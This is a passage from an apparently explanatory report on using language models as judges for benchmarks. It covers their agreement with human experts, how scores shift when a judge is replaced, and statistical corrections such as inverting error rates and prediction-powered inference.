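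The judge agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time on GDPval and 96.2% on MKA, which uses the same measure of agreement. This rise does not show a year's progress in judging, because agreement between experts rose almost as much, from 70.8% to 99.8%. MKA's criteria leave much less to the grader's opinion. The judge disagreed with an expert about 1.2 times as often as another expert did on GDPval, and about 20 times as often on MKA.

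MKA's judge and experts differed on 3.8% of verdicts, which is still a low rate, and the best candidate satisfied only 73% of the weighted criteria. The disagreement rate for the whole benchmark may differ, because experts checked only the more heavily weighted criteria and the researchers dropped some redundant passing ones.

### Marking students' work and proofs

Agreement is harder to reach when graders must decide how much a mistake matters. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 224 mathematics answers from high-school exams that experts marked step by step. A second person re-marked 50 of them and gave the same mark 82.0% of the time. Their marks never differed by two or more.

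The four judges had the same kind of step-by-step marking guide. The best, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's mark on 37.9% of answers and was at least two marks off on 26.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off on 64 answers, and in 26 of these it disagreed with the expert about how serious a mistake was. It often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error, where the marking guide allowed none.

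These candidates were students, so the low figures don't show how well the judges grade frontier models. Mao and colleagues also had language models answer the same problems as a student would, and experts marked those answers too. All four judges did better on the model-written answers. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 67.6% of them, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers, and changing the surface style of the answers didn't close the gap.

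A judge that agrees with experts on one group's answers may therefore agree with them less on another's. If judges are most accurate on reasoning that is familiar from other models, they could also be less accurate on future models that reason differently, but this experiment didn't test that.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared language-model judges with human experts on olympiad proofs. The experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or 7 as a pass. Given a correct proof for comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the expert's pass or fail on 85.5% of 200 proofs, and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more informative. It was 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B.

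### Agreement figures from 2023 to 2026

The table compares these figures with earlier ones and includes a test from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), in which people wrote their own marking criteria before scoring answers. HealthBench reports macro F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't.

| Date | Task | Judge | Candidates | Judge and people | People with each other |
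|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MT-Bench chat questions | GPT-4 | Six models of 2023 or earlier | 85% | 81% |
| June 2024 | Trivia (Thakur and colleagues) | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo | Scott's pi about 88 | 96 |
| 2025 | HealthBench medical criteria | GPT-4.1 | Models of 2025 or earlier | Macro F1 0.709 | 0.57–0.73, by theme |
| October 2025 | GDPval professional tasks | GPT-5 | Models up to GPT-5 | 65.7% | 70.8% |
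| June 2026 | School mathematics (Mao and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Students | 37.9% exact | 82.0% exact |
| July 2026 | Business questions | One fixed model | Frontier models | 40% within ten points | 46.7% within ten points |
| August 2026 | Olympiad proofs (Grayzel) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Language models | 85.5% | – |
| November 2026 | MKA professional tasks | GPT-6 Luna | Frontier models of 2026 | 96.2% | 99.8% |

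The task and the measure differ between rows, so the judges' column doesn't show whether judging has improved. The more useful comparison is within each row, where judges usually agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The exceptions are HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 was within the physicians' range, and MT-Bench, where the judge's agreement with people was higher than people's agreement with each other.

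### When the experts disagree

Two physicians often disagree about the same medical answer. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had pairs of physicians check one model's responses. The paired physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 probably reflects disagreement among physicians more than any weakness of the judge. A judge can't match every physician when physicians contradict each other.

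Suppose each expert grades 90% of a candidate model's answers correctly, and the experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts would then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the answers, while a perfect judge would agree with each expert on 90%. If a better candidate writes answers that are harder to grade, and each expert grades only 80% of them correctly, even a perfect judge would agree with each expert on only 80%.

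Experts can also share mistakes or conventions, which raises their agreement with each other without making them more accurate. A judge that disagrees with them may then be right or may be applying a different standard.

Experts may have more trouble judging strong work because the remaining differences are small or a matter of taste. When other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's in GDPval, they rated GPT-5's work better 23% of the time. In the business study, human scores were within ten points of each other less than half the time, yet reviewers found 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. Reviewers are evidently much more likely to approve someone else's score than to arrive at it independently.

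Grayzel looked at who was right when judges and experts disagreed about a proof. Three cheap judges marked 1,000 proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. Their verdict differed from the expert's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, then marked 40 of these without access to the earlier marks. Its marks matched the judges' verdict on 18 proofs and the expert's on 22.

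The sample underrepresented proofs that the judges rejected and the experts accepted. When the results are weighted to match all 121 disputes, GPT-5.5 agrees with the judges on about 48% of them. If GPT-5.5 was always right, and the verdicts shared by judges and experts were too, the judges and the experts were each correct on about 94% of the 1,000 proofs.

GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the judges. Many decisions depended on a convention, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The marking scale also caused some disputes. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the experts failed, 32 had an expert mark of 4 or 5, but the judges were instructed to use only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

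The 18 cases show that some of the measured disagreement may not be due to judge error, and that it is hard to determine how much by using a stronger model. They don't show that the judges were better than they appeared.

### Agreement among judges

Judges can also agree with each other for reasons unrelated to being right. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five language models and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

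| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did what the task required | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two questions, judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but judges agreed with people much less. The judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from the people's. The gap was smaller on the first question, which Mukherjee and colleagues consider the only one with a checkable answer.

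The difference was larger on a set of health questions, where 14 language-model judges chose between two answers. Agreement between two judges had an average kappa of 0.445, compared with only 0.128 between a judge and a person.

Averaging human ratings can hide this gap. On the first question, the correlation rises from 0.418 to 0.519 if the judge's ratings are compared with the average of all three people instead of one person at a time. That is higher than the 0.474 correlation between two people, but an average of three people's ratings is easier to match than one person's. GPT-4 had a similar advantage on MT-Bench.

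Testing a new judge against an old one is a much cheaper way to track agreement over time than hiring experts. However, if the two judges agree on 95% of answers, that could mean either that both are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

### How a steady average can hide a decline

Suppose a judge and a panel of careful experts grade 1,000 answers from an older model, and later 1,000 answers to the same questions from a newer one. The table uses made-up numbers to show how often the judge and the experts agree.

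| Questions | Number | Agreement on the older model | Agreement on the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 704 (88%) | 744 (93%) |
| Hardest | 200 | 140 (70%) | 100 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 844 (84.4%) | 844 (84.4%) |

The newer model answers ordinary questions more clearly and makes fewer borderline mistakes, so the judge and the experts agree on 40 more of those questions. On the hardest questions, the older model often gave up or wrote something obviously wrong, while the newer one writes long, plausible answers with subtle mistakes. The judge and the experts agree on 40 fewer of these, so average agreement stays the same.

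The judge has still lost much of its ability to compare the best models. Suppose two new models answer all 800 ordinary questions correctly, but one gets 120 of the 200 hardest questions right and the other gets 80. Their true scores are 92% and 88%. If the judge's verdicts on the hardest questions are no better than coin flips, it will pass about 100 of those answers from each model, and their measured scores will differ only by chance.

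HealthBench's average may hide a similar weakness. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* says that easy cases on which physicians agree dominate the average, and suggests testing judges separately on cases where physicians disagree. Such a test needs more than one physician's opinion per answer, because a single opinion on those cases is a poor guide to the grade the answer should get.

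## What happens to a series of scores when the judge is replaced?

When a judge falls behind the models it grades, the benchmark's maintainers can keep the judge and its ceiling, or replace it and lose the direct comparison between new scores and old ones.

The judge from the earlier examples accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, so a model with a true score of 95% gets a measured score of 86.5%. The maintainers then switch to a better judge, which accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. The next model has a true score of 96% and gets a measured score of 94.5%. A chart that puts both measured scores on one line shows a jump of eight points, although the true score rose by only one.

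In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They also show that a newer judge may be no better. They compared four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax on three sets of labelled comparisons. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. Gains over longer periods can be large, as on JudgeBench. Switching to every new release would therefore break the series often, sometimes without improving the judge's accuracy.

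### Replacements since 2023

The table lists the judges and baselines of three benchmarks, mostly as Lushtaku and colleagues record them.

| Benchmark | Judge | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 (2023) | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (April 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
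| MT-Bench (2023) | GPT-4 | None |
| MT-Bench in Nvidia's papers (from 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | None |

AlpacaEval changed its baseline and judge at the same time, and Arena-Hard changed its baseline, judge and prompts together. DeepSeek R1 scored 92.3% on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 57.4% on v2.0. Nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the drop came from the judge. Wang and colleagues warn that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, and readers can at least see from the version numbers that the benchmark changed.

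MT-Bench has no such version numbers. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an Nvidia paper, replaced the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo on the grounds that GPT-4 Turbo was a stronger judge. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) used a third judge, GPT-4o, for both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. An MT-Bench score can therefore come from any of at least three judges.

Mixing scores from different judges can make progress look like decline. GPT-4's original score of 8.99 is half a point higher than the 8.49 that Llama 3.1 405B got from GPT-4 Turbo a year later. But GPT-4 Turbo gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 8.12, so with the same judge Llama 3.1 405B was 0.37 points ahead.

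It is hard to find a maintained leaderboard that replaced its judge and published both sets of scores. Arena-Hard v2.0 has rankings from two judges, but it introduced them together, so neither replaced the other. The closest case for MT-Bench is *HelpSteer2*, which reports ten models' scores from GPT-4 Turbo and from the judge it replaced. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were 0.8 points lower on average and fitted Chatbot Arena's ratings better.

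The drop varied between models. Two that scored 8.39 and 8.40 with the old judge scored 7.37 and 7.52 with the new one, so a gap of 0.01 became 0.15. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports a drop at the low end of the scale, where the score for one model's answers fell from 3.36 to 2.48 when GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4. Subtracting about a point would roughly convert old scores to new ones, but it couldn't determine the order of models a tenth of a point apart.

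### Changes behind the same name

A judge can also change without the maintainers deciding to change it. Developers often offer a model both under a general name, such as GPT-4.1, and as a dated version. Unless the maintainers use the dated version, which is called *pinning*, the developer can update the model behind the name, and the benchmark's scores may shift without notice. The name "GPT-4o" can also refer to different judges. The first version of m-Arena-Hard, a multilingual benchmark, used the August 2024 release, while the second used the May 2024 release.

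Pinning a model version doesn't prevent the developer from withdrawing it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, lost one of its judges this way between its Portuguese and English parts. The study sent each judge the same test inputs at intervals, a check it calls a canary, and all 12 canaries failed when the provider began refusing requests. The canaries were mainly meant to catch silent changes in behaviour, but the study lists its hypothesis of silent drift as refuted.

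Maintainers can run a similar check by regrading a fixed set of old answers before each new release. Because the answers are the same, any change in the scores beyond ordinary variation between runs must come from the grading. The check also detects changes to the judge's instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such a change by telling the same model to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two marks when in doubt.

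### How much a score moves when nothing changes

To recognise a change of judge, maintainers need to know how much an unchanged judge's scores vary. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured that variation on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0. The candidate was GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline was o3-mini, two models with nearly equal published scores. Both models' answers stayed the same throughout.

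The main judge was a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which should make its output vary least. Yorke converted each verdict to a number from −2 (o3-mini much better) to 2 (GPT-4.1 mini much better), then averaged the numbers from the two answer orders to classify each prompt as a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke also averaged the verdicts over all prompts and rescaled the result so that 50 out of 100 meant the models were level.

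Three identical runs on the same day gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Yet on average, 21.2% of prompts changed between win, loss and tie from one run to another, which is the judge's *test-retest disagreement*. The score moved little because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties changed 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with the clearest winners. The overall rate is therefore high partly because the two models chosen were closely matched. Yorke cites a study by Ayyagari in which four judges changed only 0.13% to 9.7% of their verdicts.

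A one-point change can still alter a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's own method and compared them with published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.

In an earlier experiment, Yorke also replaced the judge, running each judge once. Yorke tried different instructions for GPT-4.1 as well. The table compares each change with the standard GPT-4.1 setup.

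| What changed | Change in score (points) | Outcomes changed | Winner reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same day) | 0.5 to 1.2 | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Nothing (May to August, unpinned) | 0.10 | 20.0% | About 2% |
| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.18 | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.97 | 35.0% | 8.5% |
| Instructions: verdict only, no reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1, called by its unpinned name, gave almost the same results in August as in May. The outcomes changed no more often than between same-day runs of the pinned version, so this comparison shows no sign that OpenAI altered the model in those three months.

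The score from Gemini was almost identical to the score from GPT-4.1, but Gemini's verdicts differed from GPT-4.1's on far more prompts than GPT-4.1's own verdicts differed when it judged again. These differences cancelled out for this candidate, but they might not for another, particularly one from the new judge's own family. A matching score for one model is therefore weak evidence that two judges are interchangeable.

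The comparison changes more than the judge model, because Gemini and Claude ran with different code and settings, and Gemini had its internal reasoning turned off. Such choices can matter a lot, as the table's last row shows. When GPT-4.1 had to give a verdict without reasoning, its share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, though that setup also dropped several other instructions, including the one to write its own answer first. Its test-retest disagreement fell to 5.6%, so the verdicts were much more repeatable, but the study has no ground truth for checking whether they were better.

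In one case, the prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples, so the answers could be checked automatically. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed all three, yet GPT-4.1, the judge in the May run, gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. Gemini and Claude preferred o3-mini's program, and so did GPT-4.1 when it ran again in August.

### Old and new OpenAI judges

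Newer judges may apply a different standard from older ones. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to read records of a coding agent's work and mark the first mistake in each record, or reply that there was none. The agent had failed in 47 of the records and succeeded in 10.

| Judge | Found a mistake in failed runs | Found a mistake in successful runs | Same answer in three passes |
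|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |

The two GPT-6 models agreed on 52 of the 57 records, while GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21. The GPT-6 models also placed the first mistake earlier, typically about a quarter of the way through a run instead of around the middle.

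Suppose a benchmark counted a run as a success whenever the judge found no mistake. Replacing the older judge, GPT-5.5, with GPT-6 Astra would lower the same agent's score from 30% (17 of 57 runs) to 5% (3 runs). The correct score is 18% (10 runs). This example exaggerates what would happen on an ordinary benchmark, because the judges' task was to locate mistakes rather than to pass or fail runs.

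The newer judges' consistency doesn't show that they were more accurate. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent many times from just before and just after each marked step to see whether its chance of success fell there. For each GPT-6 judge, 65% of the marked steps showed no fall, compared with 58% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for o3.

Generation doesn't fully explain the difference either, since GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, found mistakes in 38 of the failed runs and 3 of the successful ones, much like the older judges. But the two larger GPT-6 models' results matched closely, so anyone choosing a replacement judge may gain very little from a second opinion from the same generation.

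### Joining two series

If the old and new judges both grade the same answers from some of the models, maintainers can use those scores to convert the old series to the new scale.

With one bridging model, the simplest conversion is an *offset*. If the old judge gives the model 76% and the new judge gives it 80.4%, the maintainers add 4.4 points to every old score. This works only if the new judge raises every model by the same amount. The two judges at the start of this section don't, because the new one also spreads scores further apart. If each judge's error rates are the same for every candidate, the conversion is a straight line:

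$$\text{new score} = a + k \times \text{old score}, \qquad k = \frac{p_{\text{new}}+q_{\text{new}}-1}{p_{\text{old}}+q_{\text{old}}-1}$$

Here $k$ is 0.88/0.70, or about 1.26. Maintainers usually don't know the error rates, but they can find the line from two bridging models with different scores. The table compares the two methods. The offset uses the model at 80%, and the line uses the models at 40% and 80%.

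| True score | Old judge | New judge | Old score plus offset | Old score converted by line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48.0% | 45.2% | 52.4% | 45.2% |
| 60% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 66.4% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 93.6% | 90.9% | 93.6% |

The offset is 7.2 points too high for the weakest model and 2.7 too low for the strongest. The line is exact only because the example has constant error rates and no random variation. A line always fits two points perfectly, so maintainers need at least a third bridging model to check the fit.

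The line fails if the old judge was close to its ceiling. Suppose the old judge accepts fewer right answers from stronger candidates, as in the earlier example where $p$ falls from 0.92 to 0.80. Its scores for the four models are then 48.8%, 62.0%, 72.8% and 77.0%. A line fitted to the two weakest models converts the strongest model's 77.0% to 82.8%, nearly 11 points below the 93.6% the new judge gives it. A line fitted to the two strongest models converts the weakest model's 48.8% to 5%, but the new judge gives it 45.2%.

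A curve through all four models would fit better, but it would be steep near the top. There, one point on the old scale corresponds to more than three on the new one, so ordinary variation between runs could move a converted score by three points. If the old judge gave two models the same score, any formula based on that score will give them the same converted score, even if the new judge's scores for them clearly differ.

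Errors also build up when a benchmark changes judges repeatedly. If each conversion has an independent error of about one point, a score that has gone through four conversions has an error of about two points. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to about four.

### Three kinds of change

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested conversions between real judges. They had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Each pair of versions changed in a different way.

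Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was mainly a shift in the overall level of scores. In such cases, Zhang and Yang recommend *calibrating*, which means converting the old scores.

Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but more lenient on those they had rated highest. Adding a constant to one judge's scores can't correct both differences. A linear conversion could in principle, but the one Zhang and Yang fitted to 24 proposals failed badly, partly because Gemma 3's scores for those proposals all fell within a two-point range. In this case they recommend rescoring the old work with the new judge.

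Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific critique of each one and could list the flaws in poor proposals, but its scores didn't reflect those flaws. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the problem didn't appear on a code-review task. Maintainers shouldn't use a judge in this state, because its scores vary too little to convert to another judge's scale.

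In these cases, newer judges were also not always stricter, contrary to a common assumption. Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one.

For both Qwen and Gemma, even a line fitted to 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. This unpredictability matters less for a benchmark that averages hundreds of answers, because changes unrelated to the model being tested mostly cancel. But if the new judge favors one model's way of answering, averaging won't remove the difference. The study scored proposals rather than competing models, so it can't show how often this happens.

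Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 judge calls on work of known quality before replacing a judge. Maintainers would first check whether the new judge's scores have collapsed onto one value, then whether it reorders the work more than a rerun of the same judge would, and finally whether converting the scores is enough. A small trial can mislead about the size of the change. For example, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 trial proposals and by 0.73 on the wider set.

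### Regrading stored answers

The safest way to replace a judge is to have the new one grade every earlier model's stored answers. This puts the whole series on one scale without assuming that a linear or curved formula can convert one judge's scores into the other's. If the old judge is still available, it should also grade the next few models, so readers can see how each judge measures the same progress.

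Regrading is cheap for most text benchmarks. One Arena-Hard run takes 1,000 verdicts, so one run for each of 28 models takes 28,000. Lushtaku and colleagues report a cost of $1.14 per 1,000 verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard's instructions, so the total would be about $32. Three runs of each model, to measure test-retest disagreement, would cost under $100. A frontier judge that reasons at length would cost more.

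Benchmarks with many criteria or long pieces of work cost more to regrade. HealthBench needs about 48,000 verdicts per model, so regrading 28 models would take about 1.3 million verdicts and cost around $1,500 at the same price per verdict. PaperBench's judge cost about $66 per attempt, so regrading 100 attempts would cost about $6,600.

Lushtaku and colleagues' software, JudgeArena, makes regrading easier. It runs several benchmarks with any judge the user chooses, reuses stored answers where they exist, and records the settings of each run. The judge can be an open model, which maintainers can keep using after its developer stops supporting it. In their tests, the open model Gemma 4 31B was the cheapest judge, at $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts, and agreed with human voters as well as any other, though that agreement was low (kappa of 0.17). Switching to JudgeArena starts a new series, because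 its standard prompt asks for two scores out of 10 instead of a verdict, which makes its scores not comparable with the benchmarks' own leaderboards. Its makers also expect scores from different versions of the software not to match.

Regrading gives every model the same judge, but that judge still has a ceiling and may favour models from its own family. Regrading also can't correct wrong reference answers or make easy questions harder. If the new judge scores the best models too low, regrading applies that error consistently across the whole series.

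Whether the old and new scores can be connected also depends on what the maintainers kept. They can rescore older models with a new judge or baseline using only the stored answers, but new prompts require new answers, which they can't collect from a model its developer has withdrawn. Arena-Hard v2.0 has new prompts, so regrading the v0.1 answers with GPT-4.1 would extend the old series without connecting it to v2.0. To connect them, the maintainers would have to run several of the older models on the new prompts while those models are still available.

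## Can human labels, statistics or panels of judges correct the scores?

Regrading stored answers puts every model on one judge's scale but leaves that judge's mistakes in the scores. If the maintainers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true score from the measured one.

### Inverting the formula

Solving the measured-score formula for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{\text{measured score}+q-1}{p+q-1}$$

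For the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, a measured score of 76% can be corrected to the true score of (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. The two rates come from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs into similar and not similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The estimate of $q$ therefore depends on only three mistakes among those 94 pairs. If GPT-5.4 called 10% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%, but with five mistakes instead of three it would be 5.7%.

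The correction is this sensitive because it divides every error by the slope, $p+q-1$. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

$$\frac{1}{(p+q-1)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{N}+\frac{(1-b)^2\,q(1-q)}{n_0}+\frac{b^2\,p(1-p)}{n_1}\right]$$

where $m$ is the measured score on $N$ answers, and the calibration set has $n_0$ wrong answers and $n_1$ right ones. Suppose that $N$ is very large, the true score is 80%, and people mark 200 answers for calibration. With the best split, 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the standard error is 3.2 points. If they instead marked 200 of the candidate's own answers and ignored the judge, it would be 2.8.

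So for a single candidate, this judge makes the estimate worse. When $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9, the corrected score is more precise than human marking alone only for candidates between about 17% and 83%. For a candidate at 95%, both rates must be near 96%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval. In their test with six early chatbots, the correction reduced the bias in every chatbot's win rate, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

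### Reusing old error rates

The inversion saves labels if one calibration set can serve many candidates, which requires $p$ and $q$ to be the same for all of them. Suppose the maintainers measured $p = 0.9$ on older models, but $p$ is only 0.86 for a new model with a true score of 80%. The judge reports 72.8%, and correcting with the old rates raises this only to 75.4%. If a second new model has $p = 0.80$ and a true score of 95%, the judge reports 77.0% and the corrected score is 81.4%, so the stronger model's true lead of 15 points is only 6 points after correction.

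To have an 80% chance of detecting such a change, say a fall from 0.90 to 0.86, people would need to label nearly 500 right answers. If the candidate answers 80% of questions correctly, they would have to label about 600 answers to find that many. Those 600 labels would measure the candidate's score to within about 3 points without any judge.

Correcting scores with borrowed error rates can also be worse than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points better according to the key, but the raw scores from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

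The judge's slope was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing the slope for each model and the difference between them. A small difference doesn't prove that the models can safely share a correction. On mathematics questions the slopes were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level.

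Without any human labels, the true scores cannot be recovered. Pass-or-fail scores can still rank the candidates correctly if the judge's error rates are the same for every candidate. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that this guarantee no longer holds with three or more grades, as on MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10. Two different patterns of judge error can fit the same scores perfectly and imply opposite rankings.

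### Human labels for each candidate

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels on the candidate's own answers instead of error rates measured on other answers. Suppose a candidate's true score is 90% and the judge again has $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$.

1. The judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 83%.
2. Experts mark another 200 answers, chosen at random, and accept 180, or 90%.
3. The judge marks the same 200 and accepts 166, or 83%, so it is 7 points too strict with this candidate.
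4. Adding the 7 points to the judge's score on the 10,000 answers gives 90%.

The experts' sample already gave 90%, so in this case the judge added nothing. The judge helps when the sample is unrepresentative. If 184 of the 200 answers were right and the judge accepted 170, the experts' figure would be 92% and the judge's 85%. But the judge accepts only 83% of answers elsewhere, which suggests that the sample is too easy. The corrected estimate is 83 + (92 − 85) = 90%.

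Write $s$ for an expert's verdict and $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With $n$ labelled answers and $N$ others, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

When $N$ is large, only the last term matters, and it is small if the judge and the experts usually agree. In this example, the judge wrongly rejects 9 answers in 100 and wrongly accepts 2, so $\operatorname{Var}(s-\tilde s)$ is 0.105, which is more than the 0.09 for $\operatorname{Var}(s)$. The standard error is therefore 2.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the experts' labels alone.

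The remedy is to apply only part of the adjustment. The weighted version mixes the estimate above with the experts' own average, giving the first a weight of

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is about 0.44 and the standard error falls to 1.8 points, as if the experts had marked about 290 answers instead of 200. If the weight is chosen well, using the judge can't make the result less precise than using the labels alone. The gain depends on having plenty of unlabelled answers. If experts marked 200 answers from a benchmark of 500, the result would be only as precise as if they had marked about 246 and no judge had been used.

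In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. On mathematics it came within about a point of the true difference. It mainly requires the labelled answers to be typical of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled set has a different share of right answers from the test set. The inversion still works in that case, as long as $p$ and $q$ stay the same. The weighted version therefore can't correct this year's scores if experts have labelled only last year's answers.

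### Why the judge is worth at most twice the labels

How much can any such method save? Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method that works from these totals can be more precise than the weighted version. The judge multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth. Their main result is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge's agreement with ground truth is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score. The labels are then worth at most twice their number, however many answers the judge marks.

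In the example above, the judge agrees with the truth on 89 of 100 answers and the candidate gets 90 right. Only 8 of the 17 answers the judge rejects are wrong. A rejection is therefore more likely to be the judge's mistake than the candidate's, which makes it weak evidence about the candidate.

With a true score of 90% and 200 human labels, the margins are as follows.

| What the experts' 200 labels are combined with | Equivalent number of labels | 95% margin of error |
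|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | ±4.2 points |
| The judge in the example | About 290 | ±3.5 points |
| The best judge with 90% agreement | 360 | ±3.1 points |
| The general limit | 400 | ±2.9 points |

The third row follows from a step in Dorner and colleagues' proof, which gives a slightly tighter limit of $2b$ for a candidate with true score $b$. A crowded leaderboard would need a margin of one point, which takes about 3,460 labels without a judge and at least 1,920 with one.

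If the candidate is right wherever the judge is right, and the judge accepts every wrong answer, as in Proposition 1, the labels are worth at most 1.125 times their number. For a judge with 80% accuracy and a candidate at 90%, 200 labels are worth about 203. That judge scores the candidate at exactly 90%, so its bias is zero. But to know this, the maintainers need almost as many labels as they would to measure the candidate directly.

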